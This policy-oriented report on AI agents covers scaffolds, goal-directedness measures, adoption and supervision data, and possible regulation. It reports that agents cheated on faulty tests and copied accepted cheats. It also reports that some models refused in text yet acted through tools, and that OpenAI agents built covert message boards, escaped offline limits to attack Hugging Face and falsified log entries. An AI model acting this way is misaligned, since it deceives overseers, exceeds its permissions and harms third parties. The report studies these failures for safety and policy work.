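Even these gains may not come entirely from the software tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the Mythos Preview test, describes giving the model web search, code execution and up to three million tokens (small pieces of text). The model could therefore work through far more material than fits in one answer. The testers blocked known websites that discuss the exam, and a second model checked the records for answers copied from such sites.

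Searching and calculating also do not require the power to change the outside world. A restriction on executing changes could preserve this whole gain, while a ban on all software tools would lose it. The loss would be much larger for some office work. On GDP.pdf, a test with 100 requests about real documents, Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8%, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*. It passed 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools, which let it process the files with code.

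A scaffold can also add little. Honkaku-Bench tested Opus 4.8 on the same 70 mystery puzzles both as an agent that could open files and run code and through a single request with no second turn. The model solved four puzzles perfectly as an agent and five with a single request, though the agent earned more partial credit, averaging 46.0% against 38.2%. All the clues were already in the text and pictures, so an agent had little to find.

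The opposite case is a problem where the necessary facts don't exist yet. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) puts AI agents in simulated laboratories, where another model works out what each requested experiment would show. For one test, it selected 33 tasks whose starting material lacked the decisive data and allowed no experiments. Neither Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash solved any. With the normal number of experiments, DeepSeek-flash solved 6, and at least one of the agents tested solved 28.

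A score of zero out of 33 is unsurprising when the testers withhold the decisive data. The 28 successes are more informative. They support Branwen's argument that choosing one's own observations is valuable, though the total combines the successes of several agents. They don't show whether the system has to run the experiments itself or could leave them to people, as with the toxicity tests.

### Training and scaffolds

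SWE-bench, the project behind the benchmark, calls mini-SWE-agent's loop "just a simple ReAct agent loop". Scores on that scaffold still rose from 69.0% for GPT-5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.0% for Opus 5. Better models must account for most of the increase.

The leaderboard doesn't show how much of an improvement comes from reinforcement learning on agent tasks, the part of training a restriction would target, because a new model usually also differs from the last one in size, data and other kinds of training. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would take four runs, testing one model before and after its agentic training, each with and without a scaffold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model with a scaffold repairs 60% of faults before that training and 95% after it. The training would then account for 35 points, but a ban on it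 would still leave a serviceable agent. If the model repaired only 10% before the training, a ban would limit it much more.

The same comparison should include tests of plain question answering. If agentic training also makes a model much better at mathematics or medicine, developers who skip that training would lose those gains as well as agency.

### Measuring goal-directedness

High scores on agent tasks show ability, which differs from goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's outputs are selected because of the results they bring about. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring goal-directedness by how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume it pursues a certain goal than if we assume it acts at random.

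In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The goal hypothesis allows for an imperfect mouse, so its best version also predicts 80%. The measure then compares the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities:

```
pursuing cheese:  0.8*ln(0.8) + 0.2*ln(0.2)  =  -0.50
acting at random: ln(0.5)                    =  -0.69
score:            -0.50 - (-0.69)            =   0.19
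```

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. A mouse that wandered at random would score 0. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' earlier test, which gives a yes or no, this one gives a degree.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where a simulated agent tries to reach a target square in a wind that may blow it towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

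The measure is useful for judging tools because a system always scores zero on an outcome it can't affect. But published predictions do affect outcomes, so an inspector would have to decide which outcomes to examine, and picking the wrong ones can make the score misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little, since some goal can always be made to fit the text. The method also requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which may be impractical outside small simulations.

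Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something easier to test, namely how fully a model uses its abilities on a goal it has been given:

```
             actual result - random result
score = ---------------------------------------
        result at full ability - random result
```

If random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, and a model making full use of its abilities would reach 18 cm, then a model that reaches 17 cm scores two thirds. A weak model can score 1 by making full use of its limited abilities.

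Everitt and colleagues gave models tasks that involved stacking up to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower after taking noisy measurements, which it could repeat without limit. To estimate each model's full ability, they first tested how well it measured a single block. They then simulated which tower it would choose if it measured equally well during the larger task.

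All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, output a remark that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the test measures a fairly stable property. Instructions such as "really go for it" improved performance, but not to the level of full goal-directedness.

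Those models date from March and April 2025 or earlier, and the study left out models trained to reason at length because they often made up the environment's responses. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The study also measured only effort towards the goal in the instructions. Bengio worries about goals that nobody assigned, and a model could score 1 on stacking blocks whether or not it had such a goal.

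The later paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, but was affected by irrelevant features that looked like goals. The study also looked for information about the goal inside the network, using probes, which are small programs trained to detect particular information in a network's internal activity. Such evidence could help distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has a goal but fails to reach it.

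The next step would be to apply these tests to a model trained to be non-agentic. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments that could provide evidence for their Scientist AI design, but they report no results. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. Until there are experimental results, the claim that such a system would match agents on hard questions without acquiring goals rests on theory.

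### Refusing in words and in actions

A model that declines a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when it has software tools. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each request to five open-weight models as a plain chat message, with tools, and with both tools and added pressure. The tools could take actions such as transferring money or changing a student's grade. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for example if a call skipped a required authorisation.

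The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests in chat and how often, after such a refusal, they made an unsafe call when given software tools and normal wording.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusal, all instructions | Unsafe call after refusal, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
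| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low figure makes it look safer than it is, because it called a software tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The requests to the versions with software tools also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities, and it is hard to know how much each contributed. The models are also fairly small, have no planning or memory, and are much less capable than the leading agents.

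*Mind the GAP* (2026), by Cartagena and Teixeira, found the same mismatch within single interactions. Even with instructions that stressed safety, there were 219 cases across six models in which a model refused a request in its text but attempted it anyway through a software-tool call. Some of these calls may have been exploratory steps made before the refusal.

Looking for a cause inside the networks, Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with refusal that was weaker in four of the five models when software tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented some unsafe calls, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tried training instead, using 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. In a small pilot, three combinations of model and training method reduced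 harmful calls without losing the harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls dropped to 80.7%.

The evidence is less direct for a recent leading model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard chat tests of harmful requests. As an agent, though, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated, and it helped with the largest share of legitimate security work. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The chat and agent tests also used different requests, so nobody can subtract one result from the other as Gupta and colleagues could.

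### Agents that see each other's work

All of those tests involve one model at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid told agents not to write code to get around the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it submitted code made to pass the faulty test.

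When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

How often agents copied the same cheat depended on how it was labeled. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a rejected cheat still cheated, because the code still showed them how to pass the test.

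Some agents cheated without an earlier example to follow. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was absent. A product builder might include such a sentence without considering its effect.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first exposure, the cheating rate had reached 30%, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always last. Warnings also worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat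 had no label.

One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for about four fifths of the agents. The effect appeared in the other OpenAI models tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Opus 5.5 also had the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, so a model that does well on one kind of misconduct can do badly on another. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a deliberately broken test.

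The study compares agents working alongside other agents with agents working alone, but does not test whether acting rather than answering makes a difference. Two small open-weight models ran without an agent loop, receiving the files in the prompt and giving a single reply, and they too cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. A chatbot shown the same record could give its user the same dishonest program. Keeping the system non-agentic would give that user a chance to notice the cheat before running the program, and would stop the cheat from passing automatically to the next 255 agents.

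### What a rule on models or scaffolds could achieve

A ban on scaffolds would be very hard to enforce against anyone with access to a capable model, because scaffolds are short and already public. It could still bind companies that sell agents. Even where agents stay legal, the details of these companies' scaffolds are worth regulating, since a sentence about acceptance or a label in a shared file can change how often agents break a rule. For instance, an inspector could require that a system accept work only after the work passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends.

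A rule on models would also cover scaffolds that users build themselves, at least while the developer controls access to the model. But it is hard to decide what the rule should forbid. The wide range of scores on mini-SWE-agent shows that a weak enough model makes a poor agent, but such a model would also give poor advice. The case for banning only agentic training depends on whether developers can build a model that answers questions as well as its rivals but fails when run in an agentic loop. Comparing finished commercial models cannot show whether this is possible.

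Regulators who license models would also have to choose how to test them. A chat test would show Qwen3-14B refusing three quarters of harmful requests, but not that about half of those refusals failed once software tools were available. Testing it as a single agent would still not show what happens in a team. A licence could specify the scaffolds in which the developer must test a model, but users can write new ones after the model passes.

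## How many groups build agents, and how much autonomy users give them

Counts of AI agents range from dozens to millions, depending on what people count. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, lets businesses create their own agents. OpenAI trains the models, HubSpot supplies the scaffold, and a furniture shop might set up an agent that answers every complaint overnight. If ten thousand shops do this, there are ten thousand deployers but only one product builder and one model developer. A licence that requires tests on the model would apply to OpenAI alone, while a rule against leaving agents unattended would apply to every shop.

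### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, describe 30 agents that the public could use on 31 December 2025. To qualify, a system had to meet four criteria for agency:

- Autonomy: it can make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, which means at least L2 on the five-level autonomy scale.
- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and can reliably make at least three software-tool calls on its own.
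- Environmental interaction: it can choose its software tools and write to a computer as well as read from it.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

In the charity example, the chat answer and the search answer would fail the third criterion because neither can change a file. The overnight run would probably meet all four.

A system also had to attract enough public interest or come from a prominent enough developer. Public interest was enough if the system had at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. A developer was prominent enough if it was worth at least $1 billion or appeared on one of several lists of significant AI developers. Finally, the system had to be a general-purpose product that anyone could obtain and use without programming skills.

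Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidate systems by running research queries on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They screened these against the criteria and studied the ambiguous cases in full. They also consulted two experts on Chinese AI and compared their list with three others, which left thirty systems.

The true number of agents is much higher than the Index's count. The Index leaves out agents that companies use only internally, which could include some of the most capable. It also leaves out less popular agents from smaller companies and specialised agents, such as those for legal analysis. GitHub Copilot is missing because it only writes code, but Claude Code is included because it can use code to do other kinds of work. A platform like HubSpot's has a single entry, however many agents its customers create.

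### Who makes the 30 agents

The AI Agent Index website lists agents from 22 companies. OpenAI has five entries, Google has three, and Anthropic and Perplexity have two each. American companies make 21 of the agents and Chinese companies make five. The other four come from SAP and n8n in Germany, Opera in Norway, and the company behind Manus, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

Far fewer companies train models than build agents. According to the AI Agent Index, only eight run their own models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and five Chinese developers. Most of the others rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a rule that bound just the three American companies would affect most of the agents in the index. Some agent builders could respond by switching suppliers, since nine of the 30 agents already let users choose among models from different companies.

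Eight is also a minimum, because the count leaves out companies that train models but sell no qualifying agent. Meta, Mistral and Cohere are missing, although Gupta and colleagues tested models from each of them. A looser definition gives a larger number. Seventeen companies initially signed China's voluntary AI safety commitments, one of the lists that Staufer and colleagues used to identify significant developers, but a company can sign without training a leading model.

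Seven of the 30 agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, have open frameworks, meaning their makers have published the scaffold's code. If a regulator made OpenAI add an approval step to Codex, people could keep using older copies that lack it. Those copies would still need a model, though, so OpenAI could refuse to serve them if it could recognise them.

### What the makers disclose

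Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, using only public sources. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Companies responded regarding 23% of the agents and gave substantive comments on only four.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 fields for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. The gaps are largest for the types of agent that run with the least supervision:

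| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy level | Safety fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 in use | 66% |

Enterprise agents have two ranges of autonomy, one for when a person designs the agent step by step and another for when the person leaves it running. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but the business can turn off this requirement for agents that start automatically when a customer record changes.

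The makers of 25 of the agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about testing by outsiders. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and the agent from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had information in only one each. A company with blank fields may have tested its agent and kept the results private, but a buyer or regulator who relies on public documents would know very little about that agent's safety.

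Only four agents have safety reports that cover the agent itself. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. This gap is serious because refusals in chat often failed once Gupta and colleagues added software tools.

Public documents also show whether outsiders can recognise an agent. When a program visits a website, it sends a short label called a user-agent string, which might identify it as Chrome on Windows. The makers of seven agents publish stable labels and network addresses that a website can check. Six agents use labels like Chrome's and connect from ordinary home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent adds a cryptographic signature that proves where a request came from. For 21 of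 the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI.

Most agents have a documented way for users to stop or pause them. Four have none, although they can act on their own: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze Agents, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n's agent builder. Some enterprise platforms let a customer stop all agents at once but not individual ones, which could discourage the customer from stopping an agent that misbehaves.

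### Longer lists of agents

The 2024 AI Agent Index contained 67 systems, more than twice as many as its successor, because it used broader criteria. These were based on the four characteristics of agency that Chan and colleagues proposed, and they allowed specialised agents and academic projects. The Index sorted the systems into software, computer use, research, robotics, "universal" and "other". About half of the 67 had come out in the second half of 2024, and the later Index also found that releases were accelerating.

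AIAgentsList.com, a public directory that Staufer and colleagues used to check their own list, is much longer, with more than 600 products. The directory describes its contents as AI tools and autonomous agents, so some entries would probably fail the Index's test for agency.

The directory can still give a rough idea of how many companies build agents. The Index has 30 agents from 22 companies. At that ratio, 600 products would come from about 440 companies. The true ratio is probably closer to one product per company, because the Index is weighted toward large companies that sell several. If most of the listed products are agents, several hundred groups sell them.

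No directory of products can include the scaffolds that people write for themselves, and GitHub offers only indirect evidence of them. In a study of Claude Code users, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. This shows where agents work, but not how many different agents exist, since a single product can contribute to thousands of projects.

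### Agents released since the Index

The Index was already missing important agents by the end of 2026. Meta's Muse, a personal agent that many people use to find deals online, reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks of launch, and more than a quarter of them used it daily (Olson, *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, 2026). OpenAI's competing personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

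A government could order Meta or OpenAI to change these products. It would have more trouble with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attracted wide attention and concern in early 2026. People who have copied its code can run and alter it without asking the original developer.

Open-weight models make the same problem worse, because their users don't depend on a model developer's servers either. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. By early December, the model led other open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Someone who combines such a model with a public scaffold has a working agent that no company can switch off. A rule on model developers could still stop Moonshot from publishing the next version.

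### How many organisations use agents

In mid-2025, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed managers and staff at 1,993 companies about their use of AI, and 62% said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* divides this figure into 23% that were scaling an agent somewhere in the organisation and 39% that were only experimenting.

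The next survey, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, had 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026. The biggest change was in large organisations, those with at least $1 billion in annual revenue:

| Organisation and year | Scaling agents | Experimenting or piloting | No agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 2025 | 27% | 43% | 30% |
| Large, 2026 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
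| Smaller, 2025 | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 22% | 37% | 41% |

If each respondent counts equally, about 64% of 2026 respondents across both groups worked at organisations that were at least experimenting with agents, close to the 2025 figure. Large organisations mostly moved from trials to wider use, and few organisations of any size started using agents for the first time.

Even organisations that are scaling agents may use them in only a few departments. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that, in the same survey, 12% of respondents said they were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

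McKinsey's respondents are also not typical of businesses in general, because more than a third work for large organisations. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), compares several surveys of AI use of any kind. Nearly nine in ten McKinsey respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but in a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, only 19.8% of businesses had used it in the previous two weeks. Agents are only one kind of AI, so the share of American businesses that used an agent in those two weeks was presumably lower still.

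### Signs that demand is weak

Olson argues that agents have not caught on as the technology industry needs them to. During the week of Halloween 2026, Uber and Uber Eats handled 320 million trips. Agents arranged 500 food deliveries and four rides, or about one trip in 635,000. Uber may have missed some, since an agent that looks like an ordinary browser could order unnoticed. But even if it missed 99 out of 100, agents would have arranged fewer than one trip in 6,000.

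Some businesses have been disappointed too. Olson cites a review by the research firm Gartner that found fewer than 10% of business deployments of agents produced a "robust" return on investment. Salesforce has struggled to attract customers to its Agentforce service. Australia's Commonwealth Bank planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing agents, then reversed the decision when calls from customers surged.

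Gartner also found that agents work best on very specific tasks, such as matching invoices to purchase orders. Olson asks whether cheaper traditional software could do such work. If it could, a restriction on agents would do those businesses little harm. They might have to pay a programmer to write fixed rules for each task, but the software would still do the work.

Muse is the main counterexample among consumer products. It keeps 30% of its users after a week, which the market research firm Sensor Tower says is a higher share than ChatGPT keeps. Even so, some people have to check that it read a bill correctly or put the right items in a shopping cart. It also can't use services from Apple, Amazon and several large banks.

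In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents said AI in general had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had improved their organisation's earnings, about the same share as a year earlier. About a fifth said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

This evidence counts against the prediction that agents will quickly displace tools in every market, although Branwen's argument allows for differences between markets. Programming is the clearest case of rapid adoption. Computers can test the results, and programmers can usually undo a bad change. By contrast, letting an agent order dinner saves perhaps a minute and may result in the wrong meal.

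### How much autonomy users allow

Usage records show what people let agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, mainly from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session. Others came from its public API, through which other companies send requests to its models.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust.

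Part of the rise may instead reflect who keeps using the product. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start, while more cautious people may have used it less or stopped. The company would need to follow the same users over time to separate the two explanations.

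Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) This suggests that some of them stopped approving actions in advance and instead monitored the agent, stepping in when they saw a problem. Monitoring works only if users are watching and can react before the harm happens.

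The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though it fell somewhat afterwards. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models can't be the only cause. Users may also have attempted more ambitious tasks.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, these pauses were more common than interruptions by users. Training can influence how often a model pauses, so a rule on model developers could affect how often people get a chance to intervene, even if they have turned off approvals.

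Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 requests to use software tools made through the public interface. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, leaving roughly 270,000 with no visible human involvement. Another measure found that 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%).

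A Claude model produced these classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying conversations. Some requests may have come from tests and had no real effects. Others may have gone through human review that Anthropic couldn't see. The company also had no reliable way to tell which requests belonged to the same agent. A developer enforcing a limit on consecutive actions, like the one Osogami proposes, would therefore need customers to supply that information.

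More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which the company published to explain a change to the product. Users approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or told the program not to ask again about commands. These measures differ from those in the earlier study, so they don't show whether automatic approval became more common.

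Users approved 97% of individual requests, which doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably for harmless commands. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan may be easier to judge because it describes the whole job in ordinary language, while a single command can be hard to understand without its context. Requiring approval for each plan might therefore preserve more human judgement than requiring it for each action, though the agent could still depart from an approved plan.

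In August 2026, Anthropic stopped requiring users to approve each action by default in new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An automated check now reviews each action instead, unless the user chooses another setting. Because many people never change a default, one developer's decision can change how a very large number of agents are supervised in a single day. A regulator could likewise increase supervision by requiring a safer default.

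### How much control people want

Surveys suggest that people want more control over AI agents than heavy users of Claude Code keep. Shao, Zope and colleagues ran the largest survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts about the same tasks.

Respondents used a scale from H1 to H5, which runs in the opposite direction from the autonomy levels. At H1 the AI agent does the task alone, at H3 the person and agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5.

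Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining 25.6%.

The wording of the question makes this result harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues describe the answers as how much involvement workers want, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker with no wish to stay in control could still choose H3 because they believe the AI system would fail alone. Such answers might change as agents improve, and agents in early 2025 were much less capable than those of late 2026.

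In response to a separate question about whether they would want an AI system to do a whole task for them, workers were positive about 46.1% of tasks, even after considering the possible loss of their jobs. Their most common reason was that it would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they were positive about only 17.1% of tasks. A restriction that kept a person involved in every task would disappoint many of the people it was meant to protect, and unrestricted automation would also disappoint many of them.

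In a more recent survey that also covers life outside work, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had already used AI about 45 possible uses of agents. Each person judged one use from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health, mental health and professional work. In their written answers, many were happy for an agent to do much of the work as long as a person kept an active role, supervised it or had the final say. For the trip to Lisbon, a user might let the agent find flights and fill in the forms, but choose the booking themselves.

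People wanted more automation of a task if they had already used AI for it, trusted the agent more, or expected to save money. Experienced Claude Code users likewise approved more automatically. Neither finding shows that experience makes people want more automation, because people who like automation are more likely to have tried it. Privacy concerns varied a lot between areas of life but did not predict how much automation people wanted once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for other factors.

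People with technical knowledge still seem to want control over AI agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) includes a survey of 64 students, most of them in computer science. Of the students surveyed, 70% used AI tools daily, and only 6% preferred to delegate fully to an agent, while 42% were comfortable sharing control and 33% preferred mostly manual control. The sample is small and comes from one institution.

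Circumstances may partly explain the difference between these preferences and the usage records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on the risk, how much they trust it, how much time they have and how tired they are. Someone can want the final say and still click "approve" without reading at the end of a long day. Respondents also cared about being able to undo an action and find out afterwards what had happened. Product builders can provide both without asking users for more approvals.

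### What a rule would have to reach

Each layer has more than ten times as many groups as the one before it, and finding them all becomes harder. This matters most if a single violation could cause a catastrophe. The layers also overlap. OpenAI belongs to the first two, and a business that designs its own agent on HubSpot's platform is partly a product builder and partly a deployer.

| Layer | Approximate number | What a rule would have to reach |
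|---|---|---|
| Model developers | 8 companies behind the agents in the 2025 Index (3 American and 5 Chinese), plus others with no qualifying agent | Training and release decisions in at least two countries. It could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. |
| Product builders | At least 22 companies with prominent general-purpose agents, probably several hundred with any agent product, and an unknown number of people with private scaffolds | Permissions, default settings and stop controls, including on platforms where customers design the agents. It would also have to deal with published scaffold code. |
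| Deployers | At least 10 million people, counting only Muse's users in the United States and Canada, plus businesses and users of other agents | Everyday choices about what to delegate and approve, often on private computers, and agents that businesses leave running unattended |

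## Incident reports, and attempts to keep agents out

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the scaffold and started the runs, so it was the model developer, product builder and deployer at once. It had no plans to sell the model that did most of the damage, so a rule on products would not have applied, and no index of products would have listed the agents.

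### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traces the attack to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those probably have no solution.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they could all reach one internal server to install software, and they used it first as a message board and then as a route to the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to study what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and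 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Many agents had already worked out the hidden data by cheating, but they had also read a paper describing a second check for whether an agent had used the intended weakness. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how that check worked, though OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

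Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, then joined it. One paused over this, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part. Those that took part ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. The first message from one agent to others appeared on 12 May, during a training run, and an internal team noticed these messages in late May. The managers who dealt with a server failure in early July didn't know about the messages. Their repairs accidentally erased the agents' message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to identify its own agents as the source.

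A ban on reinforcement learning for long tasks with software tools could have prevented the attack, since it would have applied two months earlier. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, which fits Bengio's hypothesis about the effects of rewards. An inspector who tested only models awaiting release would have examined the research model too late or not at all.

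A rule on use that required a person to approve each command could also have worked, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Reading just the messages the agents posted on the board in a little over five days would take about 194 hours, at ten seconds each. A company that had to approve every command would have to run far fewer agents.

OpenAI's own evidence, produced after it knew what to look for, is a reason to doubt that only a ban could have prevented the attack. In a later test, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the scaffold and instructions from ChatGPT. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already had strong safeguards for its products and had not applied them to the test in which the attack occurred,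 and a company can neglect an approval rule in the same way.

METR's report also shows why inspectors checking compliance would need logs that agents can't alter. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small experiments, but it can't exclude subtler ones. The records were too long for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account.

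### A British test that reached a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in the same month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no agent had to escape from anything.

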